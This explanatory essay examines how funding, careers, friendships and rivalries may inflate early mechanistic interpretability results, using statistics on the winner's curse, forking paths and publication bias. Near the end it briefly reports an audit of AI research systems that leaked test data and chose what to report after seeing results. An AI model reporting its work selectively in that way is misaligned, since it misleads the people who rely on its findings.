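# Incentives and excitement in interpretability research: how far to trust early results

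## What is an early interpretability result, and what does it mean to be excited about one?

Interpretability research tries to explain what an artificial intelligence (AI) model computes internally. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of many connected arithmetic units whose settings are learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Engineers can record every number inside a network as it runs, but they usually cannot explain why those numbers lead to one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for the specific parts and steps of the computation.

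People who worry about AI safety want these explanations for practical reasons. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that without them it is hard to diagnose a model's failures, repair them or certify that the model is safe. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay, says success might let developers turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and watch a deployed model with something close to a continuous brain scan. The field is very far from this, as the essay acknowledges. Anthropic's researchers say in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that understanding a model's computation takes a few hours of work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

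An early result is a finding that researchers announce before other groups have repeated it or tested it on other models. Judging one requires knowing a few terms.

### Neurons, features and the tools for finding them

A neuron is one unit inside a neural network, and its activity is a number that changes with the input. Some neurons have an evident job. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that detect curves. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. (Nick Cammarata, a researcher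 at the startup Goodfire, has since argued that a well-known neuron of this kind simply detects pointed objects, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.)

Because neurons are awkward units of analysis, researchers speak of features. A feature is a concept or property, such as "text in Arabic script", that a model represents internally, whether or not a single neuron corresponds to it. The term is loosely defined, and Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without committing firmly to any.

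Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. The team added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

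Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one of several explanations for it. Bricken and colleagues describe a case where superposition is not the explanation. A network with a single on-off neuron must predict the next word from four equally common features. Only one feature is present at a time, and each determines the next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, it identifies the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three possibilities, so the average error (in the usual logarithmic measure) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two features, it always leaves two possibilities, and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

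A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to split a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. It rewrites the list of neuron activities, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of neuron activity that represents one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many features at once. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, using 8 billion samples of the layer's activity.

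A probe is a simpler tool. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to tell whether the film review the model is processing is favourable. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) stresses that the network may not use it.

A baseline is a simpler or random method that a new method must beat before its success means anything. In one test, Anthropic used ordinary neurons as the baseline for SAE features. A human evaluator scored both for interpretability without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher. The result can change with a harder baseline, as discussed below.

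### One finding in three layers

A claim in this field usually contains a result (what the researchers measured), an interpretation (what they think it shows) and an outlook (what it could mean for the field). People tend to state all three together, saying for example that a unit fires on certain texts, so it represents a concept, so models can be read. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found shows how much more evidence each of these inferences needs.

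The result is a set of counts. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, roughly 620 times its ordinary share. That share was only 25% where the feature was least active, and 98% above an activity of 5. The feature also missed the Arabic prefix "al-" five times in a random set of examples, and a different Arabic feature fired in those places.

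Interpreting the feature as representing Arabic script implies that this pattern of activity plays a part in how the network handles Arabic. The counts cannot establish that, because an SAE learns from a record of the network's activity and could pick up regularities of the training text that have no bearing on what the network does. Bricken and colleagues ran further experiments to test this. When they set the feature to zero, the network's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also fixed it at its maximum while the network was continuing a list of numbers, and the output changed in line with the label. Finally, they trained a second network from a different random starting point and found a very similar feature there, with a correlation of 0.91. These results are good evidence for the interpretation, but they concern only one feature in a very small model.

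The outlook needs a different kind of evidence. For models to be readable, most features would have to behave like this one, together they would have to account for most of what the network does, and the method would have to work on vastly larger models. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the Arabic feature and a few others because these were easy to analyse, but they argue from a broader survey that the typical feature is interpretable too. Their model had only one layer. They chose it partly because a feature's effect on the output is almost linear there, and they concede that this makes the findings less likely to carry over to deeper models, though they were encouraged by other groups' work on such models.

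In its announcement, Anthropic went further than the experiments. It hoped to monitor and steer models from the inside, and felt that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the paper, said that he was "now very optimistic" about superposition and that it had become "primarily an engineering problem". *What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him and notes that other researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical about SAEs, which have since had a mixed record.

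Olah's remark is a report of excitement, meaning a researcher's statement that a result is important or promising, as distinct from the data behind it. Such a report may well rest on knowledge that outsiders lack. But it is much harder to check than a count of tokens, since "very optimistic" comes with no date and no threshold at which it would turn out wrong. It is also often unclear what the excitement is about. A researcher may be delighted with a clean measurement while the audience hears that safety is nearly solved. When Cammarata announced his findings in October 2026, an OpenAI employee thought the announcement might go down as "a major moment in scientific history", while *I Can See Everything* judged the same work solid but in some ways overstated. *The Beauty of Something Grown* is enthusiastic but allows that Cammarata could be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what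 it means.

### Why a wrong reading is hard to catch

If an image classifier labels a cat as a dog, anyone with the photograph can show the mistake, but nobody has the correct answers for what goes on inside a language model. Researchers can get round this by testing their methods on invented data for which they do know the answer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) packed 3,200 made-up features into 100 dimensions and trained four SAE designs to find them. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally pass for a decent score. Yet three of them had recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best had recovered 43%. On a real model, the experimenters would have seen the 71% but could not have known how many features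 were missing. The test does assume that superposition is true, and real networks may be organised differently.

The field also lacks an agreed measure of success. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to show whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on several indicators, including whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection. Two years later, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reported that there was still no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, and warned that findings rest on human interpretation.

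Even a sensible-looking score can be misleading. Much mechanistic work tries to find circuits, small subsets of a network's parts that carry out a given task. Researchers commonly grade a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows in controlled experiments that this grade can rank a worse circuit above a better one. Reference circuits are not a safe standard either. On one of the paper's tasks, the reference circuit gave the full model's answer in only 34% of held-out cases, and three of the four automatic methods found circuits that did slightly better.

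Plausible labels are easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with randomized weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe classified the sentences better than chance. The correlations disappeared after a statistical correction. According to the paper, a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, in which case more data of the same kind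 will not help to choose between them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this sort of baseline to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random parameters. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to pick out the words that activate it using only that description. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The features differed, though. Those from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became more abstract in the later layers. An accurate label can therefore describe the input text while showing little about what the model learned.

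### How a report becomes too rosy

Under these conditions, a report can be more favourable than the facts for quite different reasons, one of which is honest error. Scientists who published chance findings from the standard brain-scan analysis before 2009 were following accepted practice, and they would have been wrong whatever they had hoped to find.

Selection can also mislead, even when every published sentence is true. A team might examine a hundred features and show only the five clearest, or try ten methods and write up only the one that worked. Bricken and colleagues disclosed their cherry-picking, but readers who learn about the Arabic feature second-hand may never see the disclosure.

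Motivated judgement is harder to see. A researcher who hopes for a certain answer weighs the evidence slightly in its favour without noticing. The danger is greatest when the test depends on the researcher's impression. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense at first but became intelligible on closer inspection. That may be what happened, and closer inspection is good practice. But if only the puzzling features get a second look, the number judged interpretable can rise but not fall.

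Deliberate exaggeration is the only one of the four that is dishonest, because the speaker knows the evidence is weaker than they make it sound. Outsiders can rarely establish that an exaggeration was deliberate, because that depends on what the speaker believed at the time.

All of this applies to negative reports as well. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simpler version of their experiment, with all features equally common, and there one of the four designs recovered 99.9% of them. That result is in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives only the 7–9%, so someone who reads only the abstract will come away with a more negative view than the full results support.

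An incentive is a reward or penalty, in money, career or standing, that depends on what a researcher finds or says. Whether incentives lead interpretability researchers to overrate their results is a separate question from how much evidence their excitement gives that the field is making progress. A researcher's excitement carries information only if they are more excited about good results than about poor ones. This may be true even of a researcher with every reason to oversell, while someone with nothing to gain may be excited about everything.

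## What do funders, employers and colleagues reward?

Grants, AI companies and, increasingly, venture capital fund the work of interpretability researchers. In July 2025 Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on the subject full time. In a field that small, a few funders and employers can affect most careers. Many of their payments are public, but it is much harder to find out whether the money changes what researchers say about their results, and most claims that it does are inferences.

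### Grants, salaries and venture capital

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major philanthropic funder of AI safety research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a May 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, discloses its funding but not the amounts. Three of the twelve authors have grants from Coefficient Giving, and others have support from public research agencies, fellowships and a grant linked to Samsung. A funder that wants to make AI safer has reason to prefer work that looks promising for safety, and applicants know this. But these grant-holders complained in the paper that interpretability has had too little practical effect, so their funding evidently did not stop them from criticizing the field. However, a paper calling for better interpretability research poses little risk to interpretability funding.

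AI companies that employ interpretability teams also sell the models those teams study, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has stated a commercial motive for the research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations. One of his examples was mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and so keeps opaque models out. He also advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

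People disagree about how much this motive shapes the research. In one online discussion among people who follow AI safety, two commenters gave different views, neither with evidence from inside a team. One guessed that members of Anthropic's interpretability team want to do work that excites their colleagues, and that their colleagues are most excited by whatever improves the product. The other thought that such teams choose their research directions almost freely, and that the company influences them mainly through hiring and culture.

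Venture capital adds a different pressure, because investors pay now for what a company might be worth years later. Goodfire is the best-documented case. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first round in August 2024, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Some of the money came from a fund that Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic, according to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. Menlo then led a $50 million round, which Goodfire announced on 17 April 2025. Anthropic joined that round too, making its first direct investment in another company. On 5 February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing the total for the three rounds to $207 million.

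In the February announcement, Goodfire said that it had used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) and had found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the inside of a biological model. It also called interpretability "the most important technical problem of our generation" and said that the company might be able to solve it. The first two claims are about results and their interpretation, but the valuation depends heavily on the last claim, which is about the outlook.

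Contrary Research, which is linked to an investment firm, reported in 2025 that Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens for its interpretability tool, Ember. At the top price, Goodfire would have to process about 79 trillion tokens to take in $150 million. The company has since moved towards custom work for selected partners, so these prices are a poor guide to its current income, but they do show how much an interpretability startup's valuation can depend on expected progress.

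None of this requires the founders to be cynical. Contrary Research quotes a post that Ho wrote in December 2023, before he founded Goodfire, arguing that for-profit organisations could grow faster than non-profits and so bring more resources into safety work. Someone who believes that has an idealistic reason, as well as a financial one, to want Goodfire's valuation to rise. Both reasons would influence his judgement in the same direction, and an outsider could not tell which one was affecting it.

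In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the interpretability startup Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which shows how much interpretability could be worth to a large AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were investigating how OpenAI's AI had caused several security breaches. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays further details from the same report in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The two sides did not agree on an acquisition, because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

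In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi invited readers to draw their own conclusions from this about Goodfire's motives. The refusal suggests that money matters to the company. People who knew they were overselling would have had a strong reason to accept, so the refusal also suggests that the company's managers believe their own forecasts, though those forecasts could still be wrong.

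Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will examine models during training to find and fix faults, and that Goodfire will publish some findings, though its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI presented the work as part of a programme of independent assessment, but thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work.

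One researcher's work can matter in such negotiations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher whose October essay argued that most neurons are readable. This links a research claim to commercial interest in the researcher's employer. The article does not show that the prospect of a deal affected what Cammarata wrote, and he had been studying the neurons for many months.

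### Publication, hiring and training

University researchers depend less on investors and more on reviewers. Orgad and colleagues argue that reviewers may accept a paper just because its method is new, but dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". Interpretability, unlike most of machine learning, has no agreed measure of success, so researchers have little incentive to test whether their methods are useful in practice.

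Orgad and colleagues propose judging more of the field's work by whether it is "actionable", meaning that a finding leads someone outside interpretability research to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A paper scores higher if it specifies the decision precisely and if someone has tested whether the decision helps. They also want researchers to stop "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and to compare them with ordinary alternatives too, such as rewording a model's instructions.

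They offer little data on the rewards themselves. Their one figure from peer review comes from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This suggests that usable findings are scarce even in papers submitted to a workshop on the subject. It doesn't show that reviewers prefer novelty, since these reviewers were criticising papers for lacking a use.

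Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study whose first author, Marius Mosbach, is also their co-author. It found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas and seldom as the reason for changing how they build or evaluate models. Poor incentives could explain this, but so could methods that don't yet work well enough, which Orgad and colleagues list as a separate problem. Their account of the incentives is plausible, and they know the field's reviewing from the inside, but the account rests on their experience.

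Not everyone wants the rewards to change. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Rewarding usefulness more would also tempt researchers to exaggerate how useful their work is. Startups already face this temptation, since "We halved hallucinations" is likely to impress a customer more than a better theory of features.

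Employers use optimism about the field to recruit. After describing recent breakthroughs, Amodei advertised jobs and told scientists that it was an ideal time to join the field. The announcement of Goodfire's $150 million in funding describes how staff put academic careers on hold and how Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, left a research team he led at Google DeepMind, then ends with an invitation to apply. People who have made such moves have staked several years on the field's success. It would be natural for them to read ambiguous results generously, although they may have moved because the evidence had already convinced them.

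Newcomers often enter through short training programmes, such as MATS, in which established researchers mentor them for a few months. Goodfire announced its own fellowship in October 2025. Participants who want a job afterwards need something to show by the end, which favours projects with a clear scope and quick feedback. In an online debate about the field's popularity, one researcher said that interpretability offers both, whereas many other approaches to AI safety are "utterly soul grinding" because progress is so hard to see. These incentives probably produce many small, fast results. The results are not necessarily too positive, since a participant could also finish with a convincing negative finding.

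### Is interpretability popular because it helps build stronger models?

The same debate began with a more serious accusation, in a forum essay that compared interpretability to the American space programme. The programme took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak, partly, the essay argued, because landing a rocket on the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could still tell themselves that they were working on a great scientific endeavour. In the same way, interpretability might show AI companies where their models are inefficient, and so help them build more powerful ones, while the researchers believed they were doing pure safety work.

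If companies fund interpretability for its commercial value, that would affect how far its results can be trusted. The field's growth would be poor evidence that it is making AI safer, and researchers who want to feel that their work is good for the world would have a reason not to look closely at who benefits.

The main objection was that the commercial value had not materialised. One researcher said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in model capabilities that would not have happened anyway, and warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as proof that it works. On this view, interpretability is popular because researchers can make visible progress on it. They may be choosing problems that are tractable over ones that matter more, but a hidden commercial motive isn't needed to explain that choice. Another person replied that Chris Olah's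 work had shaped how many engineers think about neural networks, much as a good algebra textbook might, without leading to a traceable product. The first researcher answered that such diffuse benefits are usually underfunded, because no single company can capture them. If so, they cannot explain why companies fund the work.

Others suggested that interpretability attracts people because it teaches skills that transfer to well-paid engineering jobs, and because employers know how to assess it. One commenter was confident that a good number of young researchers choose the field partly for this reason. Another asked whether people who already like machine learning engineering instead drift towards the branch of safety research that most resembles it. The essay's author conceded that interpretability could be popular mainly because it is accessible, but stood by the claim that it could also strengthen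 models.

More recent evidence gives the accusation somewhat more support. Orgad and colleagues say the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, directly influenced the design of Mamba, a newer type of network. Goodfire now says it is investing more in using interpretability to train models. Both claims come from people who want interpretability to be useful, and neither shows what would have happened without it. Reducing hallucinations also makes a model more reliable, which is part of what safety researchers want. Companies have stated their commercial hopes, but there is no good evidence that those hopes explain why so many researchers work on the problem.

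### Friendship, admiration and the wish for good news

The most prominent promoters of interpretability tend to know each other. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei calls Olah "my friend and co-founder" and thanks both Olah and Goodfire's McGrath for comments on a draft. Anthropic invested in Goodfire the same month, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* includes an endorsement from Amodei, who calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Three months later, Ho thanked Olah for feedback on his own case for optimism, which also quotes Amodei's description of "a race between interpretability and model intelligence".

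Anthropic's stake was only $1 million, according to IT之家, so the direct financial return can hardly have mattered to a company of its size. The endorsement was probably worth more to Goodfire than the money. Asking knowledgeable colleagues for comments is good practice, and readers can't tell from an acknowledgment whether those colleagues encouraged the author or urged caution. But in a field of 150 people, most researchers know each other, and it is harder to publicly criticize a friend's work than a stranger's.

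After Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly about changing course, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked him on a forum and said the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture". The sceptic named Olah as the object of the worship and described him as "a close friend of the inner circle". The sceptic also wrote that the approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable.

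So many readers disagreed that the sceptic added a note expressing surprise and asking them to mark the parts they objected to. One commenter thought the criticism was fair but applied to society in general, and saw some value in heroes as motivation. Another defended the community's belief that a few people have far more influence than the rest, and didn't want to lose that insight while correcting its excesses. But they agreed that the community overvalues theory and underuses simple baselines. The first commenter then pointed out that being important is different from being famous, because someone can get the credit for an idea that others would soon have had anyway.

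The exchange was only about how much great individuals matter in general. Nobody cited a case of researchers accepting a weak result because it was Olah's. Establishing the charge would require such a case or, better still, a comparison of how researchers judge signed and unsigned work. Olah's influence on what people chose to study is much easier to see. Amodei credits him as one of the first to try to study the inner workings of neural networks systematically, and says that Anthropic made interpretability central to its direction from the start.

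Promising interpretability results also offer relief from fear. Hindustan Times observes that optimism is rare among people trying to build AI safely, and many of them think an AI they cannot understand might cause a catastrophe. When Cammarata's essay appeared, the OpenAI employee who called it a possible landmark in scientific history had already heard about the findings from Cammarata. According to *I Can See Everything*, the employee added that the news was so good that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, would have to lower his estimate of the chance of doom.

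Another reader noticed that OpenAI staff who did not work on interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers thought it was fine. This is one person's impression of a social media feed, but if it is accurate, it does not fit the idea that career rewards drive the enthusiasm. The interpretability researchers had the most to gain from a famous success in their field, yet they were calmer. Expertise or professional rivalry might explain their reaction.

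### What sceptics and rivals stand to gain

Scepticism also brings rewards. If reviewers like novelty, a paper that overturns a popular method should appeal to them as much as one that introduces a method. The *Sanity Checks* abstract left out the paper's most favourable result, which is consistent with an incentive to make a negative finding look striking. Critics can also build a reputation for foresight. The sceptic who complained of genius worship linked to earlier criticisms and mentioned having left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems years before. That person may have been right, but would have found it awkward to welcome a success.

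A failed claim can damage the person who made it, which ought to encourage caution. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* notes that Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and its survey of a language model preliminary. He had helped write the earlier work he was reinterpreting, so he knew that a widely accepted reading can turn out to be wrong. But the size of the penalty is unclear. The forum sceptic praised Nanda because "most people pivot quietly", and if that is true, researchers can usually abandon a failed idea with little penalty. The penalty should be largest for specific claims with deadlines. Anyone will be able to check at the end of 2027 whether Anthropic has met Amodei's goal, whereas Ho's confidence that Goodfire can build the right tools has no deadline.

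Competitors may want to play down each other's results. Nanda, whose employer has its own interpretability team and competes with the AI companies that Goodfire serves, told readers that Cammarata's essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Rivalry could have influenced that judgment, but Nanda also has a reason to want the field to look promising, since this presumably helps the budget of the team he leads. More importantly, he argued that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Other researchers can check that argument by examining the definition and the neurons, whatever they think of Nanda's motives.

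Some organisations and individuals base their case on the problem being unsolved. Yudkowsky's warnings would lose some of their force if people could reliably read an AI's intentions. IBTimes UK reports that he responded to the essay with a critical parable. Yet *I Can See Everything* reads him as having become slightly less pessimistic, which is not what a purely self-interested pessimist would do. Groups such as METR, which test AI systems and investigate their failures, have work partly because nobody can certify a model by looking inside it, so they could lose some of that work if interpretability succeeded completely. This is an inference from their line of work, not evidence that anyone at METR has downplayed an interpretability result.

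Anthropic and Goodfire both benefit from saying that AI models are poorly understood and that interpretability is making progress. Goodfire has to persuade customers that they don't understand current models and that it can help. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability is advancing fast enough to deserve more investment, but is still too immature for governments to require companies to use it. He also argues that because the problem is unsolved, the US should restrict chip exports to China, since a lead of one or two years would give researchers time to finish. He says he would favour these policies anyway, and they may well be right. But they suit an American AI company, and the argument for them is strongest if interpretability is neither hopeless nor nearly done.

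## How can rewards inflate results without anyone lying?

Rewards for good-looking results can affect which results a team writes up, how it analyses them, how hard it looks for mistakes and which methods newcomers copy. Each of these can inflate a claim that the researchers believe.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a team tries ten ways of splitting a model's activity into features and scores each one for how understandable its features are. All ten methods are equally good, but the team tests them on only one model and a few thousand texts, so each score is too high or too low by a random amount, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 1. The team then writes up the method with the best score. That method probably came first because its error happened to be large and positive, and its score will be about 1.54 too high on average.

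This is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. It also occurs in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has often underestimated the cost. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it affects anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. The overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. In the paper's table, which is reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), it averages 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

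Real methods differ in quality, so suppose that their true worth also varies, again with a standard deviation of 1. The scores now vary more widely, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the best of ten scores about 2.2 above the average. Half of the variation in the scores is real and half is error. On average, then, only half of the winner's lead is real, and the method is worth about 1.1. For bell-shaped variation the general rule is

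expected true lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true worth and σ that of the errors.

Choosing the top scorer was still the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who studied the same problem independently, stresses that the mistake is expecting the winner to be as good as its score, not choosing it. The winner scored 2.2 and was worth only 1.1, but a method picked at random would have been worth 0 on average. More testing narrows the gap between score and worth. If the team averaged its scores over four models with independent errors, σ would fall to 0.5, and the winner would score about 1.7 and be worth about 1.4.

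Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the optimizer's curse by moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. This requires some idea of how much the options really differ, and Ben-Haim asks where that idea would come from. Interpretability researchers are poorly placed to answer because they have no agreed measure of success.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first thought. They calculated that if three options differed in true worth by steps of one unit, the overestimate would drop from 0.85 to 0.22. Their 2007 *Correction* fixed an error in the simulation and raised the second figure to 0.54. Errors that affect every option alike also weaken the curse. If the texts happened to be easy for all ten methods, every score would be too high, but picking the best one would add little error.

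A team with nothing to gain would overestimate the best of its ten methods by as much as a team seeking rewards would. Rewards matter because reviewers, investors and readers want to hear about the winner, so the team has little reason to describe the nine methods that lost. Without those results, readers can't tell how far to discount the winning score. Selection also happens more than once: researchers pick their clearest features for the paper, their employer picks its best papers to announce, and people online share the most striking announcements. A critic who tests ten equally good methods and publishes only the worst result will make that method look about 1.54 standard deviations worse than it is.

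### Forking paths

A team that runs only one analysis can also choose it in a way that favours success. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe researchers who choose a reasonable analysis after seeing the data, but would have chosen another, equally reasonable one if the data had been different. This differs from "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best, so researchers who know they did not fish can easily assume they have no problem.

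One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The researchers measured arm circumference and found a stronger link among richer and higher-status men, but they did not find that men with bigger arms were more opposed to redistribution overall. In the American data, the stronger link appeared only after they dropped two survey questions they considered unreliable. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions depended on the data, and a different pattern could have supported the same theory.

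Interpretability researchers face similar choices. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps, which are splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. If the test fails, they write, researchers must improve either the split or the description. This is sensible, but a team that keeps revising until a description passes, and then stops, has chosen its analysis based on the data.

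A team looking for the part of a language model that represents deception must choose a layer of the network, a set of example texts, the level of activity that counts as firing, and how broad a label to use. The team can explain a signal that appears only in a late layer by saying that abstract concepts form late, and one that appears early by saying that deception is basic enough for the model to detect at once. A part that responds to lies in dialogue but not to false news reports might represent the intent to deceive, while one that does the opposite might represent falsehood.

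Four layers, three sets of texts, three thresholds and three label definitions of different breadth give 108 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of succeeding by luck, trying 14 would make at least one lucky success more likely than not. Real analyses overlap, so a team would have to try more than 14, but it will remember running only one.

It is especially easy to make a label too broad without meaning to, because a vague enough label fits almost any neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of texts, and its strongest examples are about football referees, tax audits and school exams. "Football" is clearly wrong, but "rules and judgement" fits all three. If the next examples are a chess opening and a recipe, the label can be broadened to "structured activity" to fit those as well.

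Suppose the label eventually becomes so broad that it applies to 90% of all texts, including every text on which the neuron fires. None of the neuron's strongest examples now contradict the label, but it is nearly useless for prediction, because the neuron fires on 1.1% of the texts that fit it, compared with 1% of texts in general. A narrower label that applied to 2% of texts and caught only half of the neuron's firing would be much more informative, because the neuron would fire on a quarter of the texts that fit it. To notice the difference, researchers have to look at texts that fit the label but don't make the neuron fire, which never appear in a list of its strongest examples. Neel Nanda raised this kind of worry when he objected that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

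Gelman and Loken add that flexible analysis does little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Interpretability researchers can record a network's activity exactly and collect very large samples (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion), so they should be less likely than psychologists to mistake noise for a pattern. But more samples from the same network won't show what a pattern means or whether it occurs in other networks. Flexible analysis in this field therefore probably distorts interpretations more often than results.

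Readers of a finished paper can rarely see what other analyses the team could have chosen. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of two AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. The faults included leaked test data and choosing what to report after seeing the results. In a dataset the auditors built for the purpose, detection was 53.7% accurate from the manuscripts alone and 81.5% accurate with records of the work as well. Human researchers may hide their choices better or worse than these systems do. Researchers can rule out many alternative analyses by publishing their analysis plan before they look at the data, a practice known as preregistration.

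### How bias changes the share of true findings

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for what bias does to a whole field:

PPV = ([1 − β]R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive findings that are true. R is the ratio of true to false ideas among those that researchers test, so R = 0.25 means one true idea for every four false ones. α is the chance that a false idea passes its test by luck. β is the chance that a true idea fails its test, so the test's power is 1 − β. Among analyses that should have come out negative, the bias u is the proportion that researchers report as positive anyway. Ioannidis counts any feature of the design, data, analysis or presentation that has this effect as bias, so forking paths qualify even if nobody intended to mislead.

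Suppose interpretability researchers test 500 ideas of the form "this feature represents that concept", of which 100 are true and 400 are false (R = 0.25). With a power of 0.8, the tests confirm 80 of the true ideas. With α = 0.05, 20 of the false ideas also pass by luck. Without bias, then, 80% of the 100 positive findings are true.

Now let u = 0.2, so that a fifth of the negative results become positive. The researchers now report positive results for 4 of the 20 true ideas they would otherwise have missed, but also for 76 of the 380 false ideas they would otherwise have rejected. They have 180 positive findings in total, of which 84, or about 47%, are true. Judged by its number of positive findings, the field appears almost twice as productive as before, though it has gained only four true ones.

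Ioannidis expects more bias where money is at stake, where researchers are committed to a theory or to their own earlier findings, and where methods are flexible. He gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only the best results.

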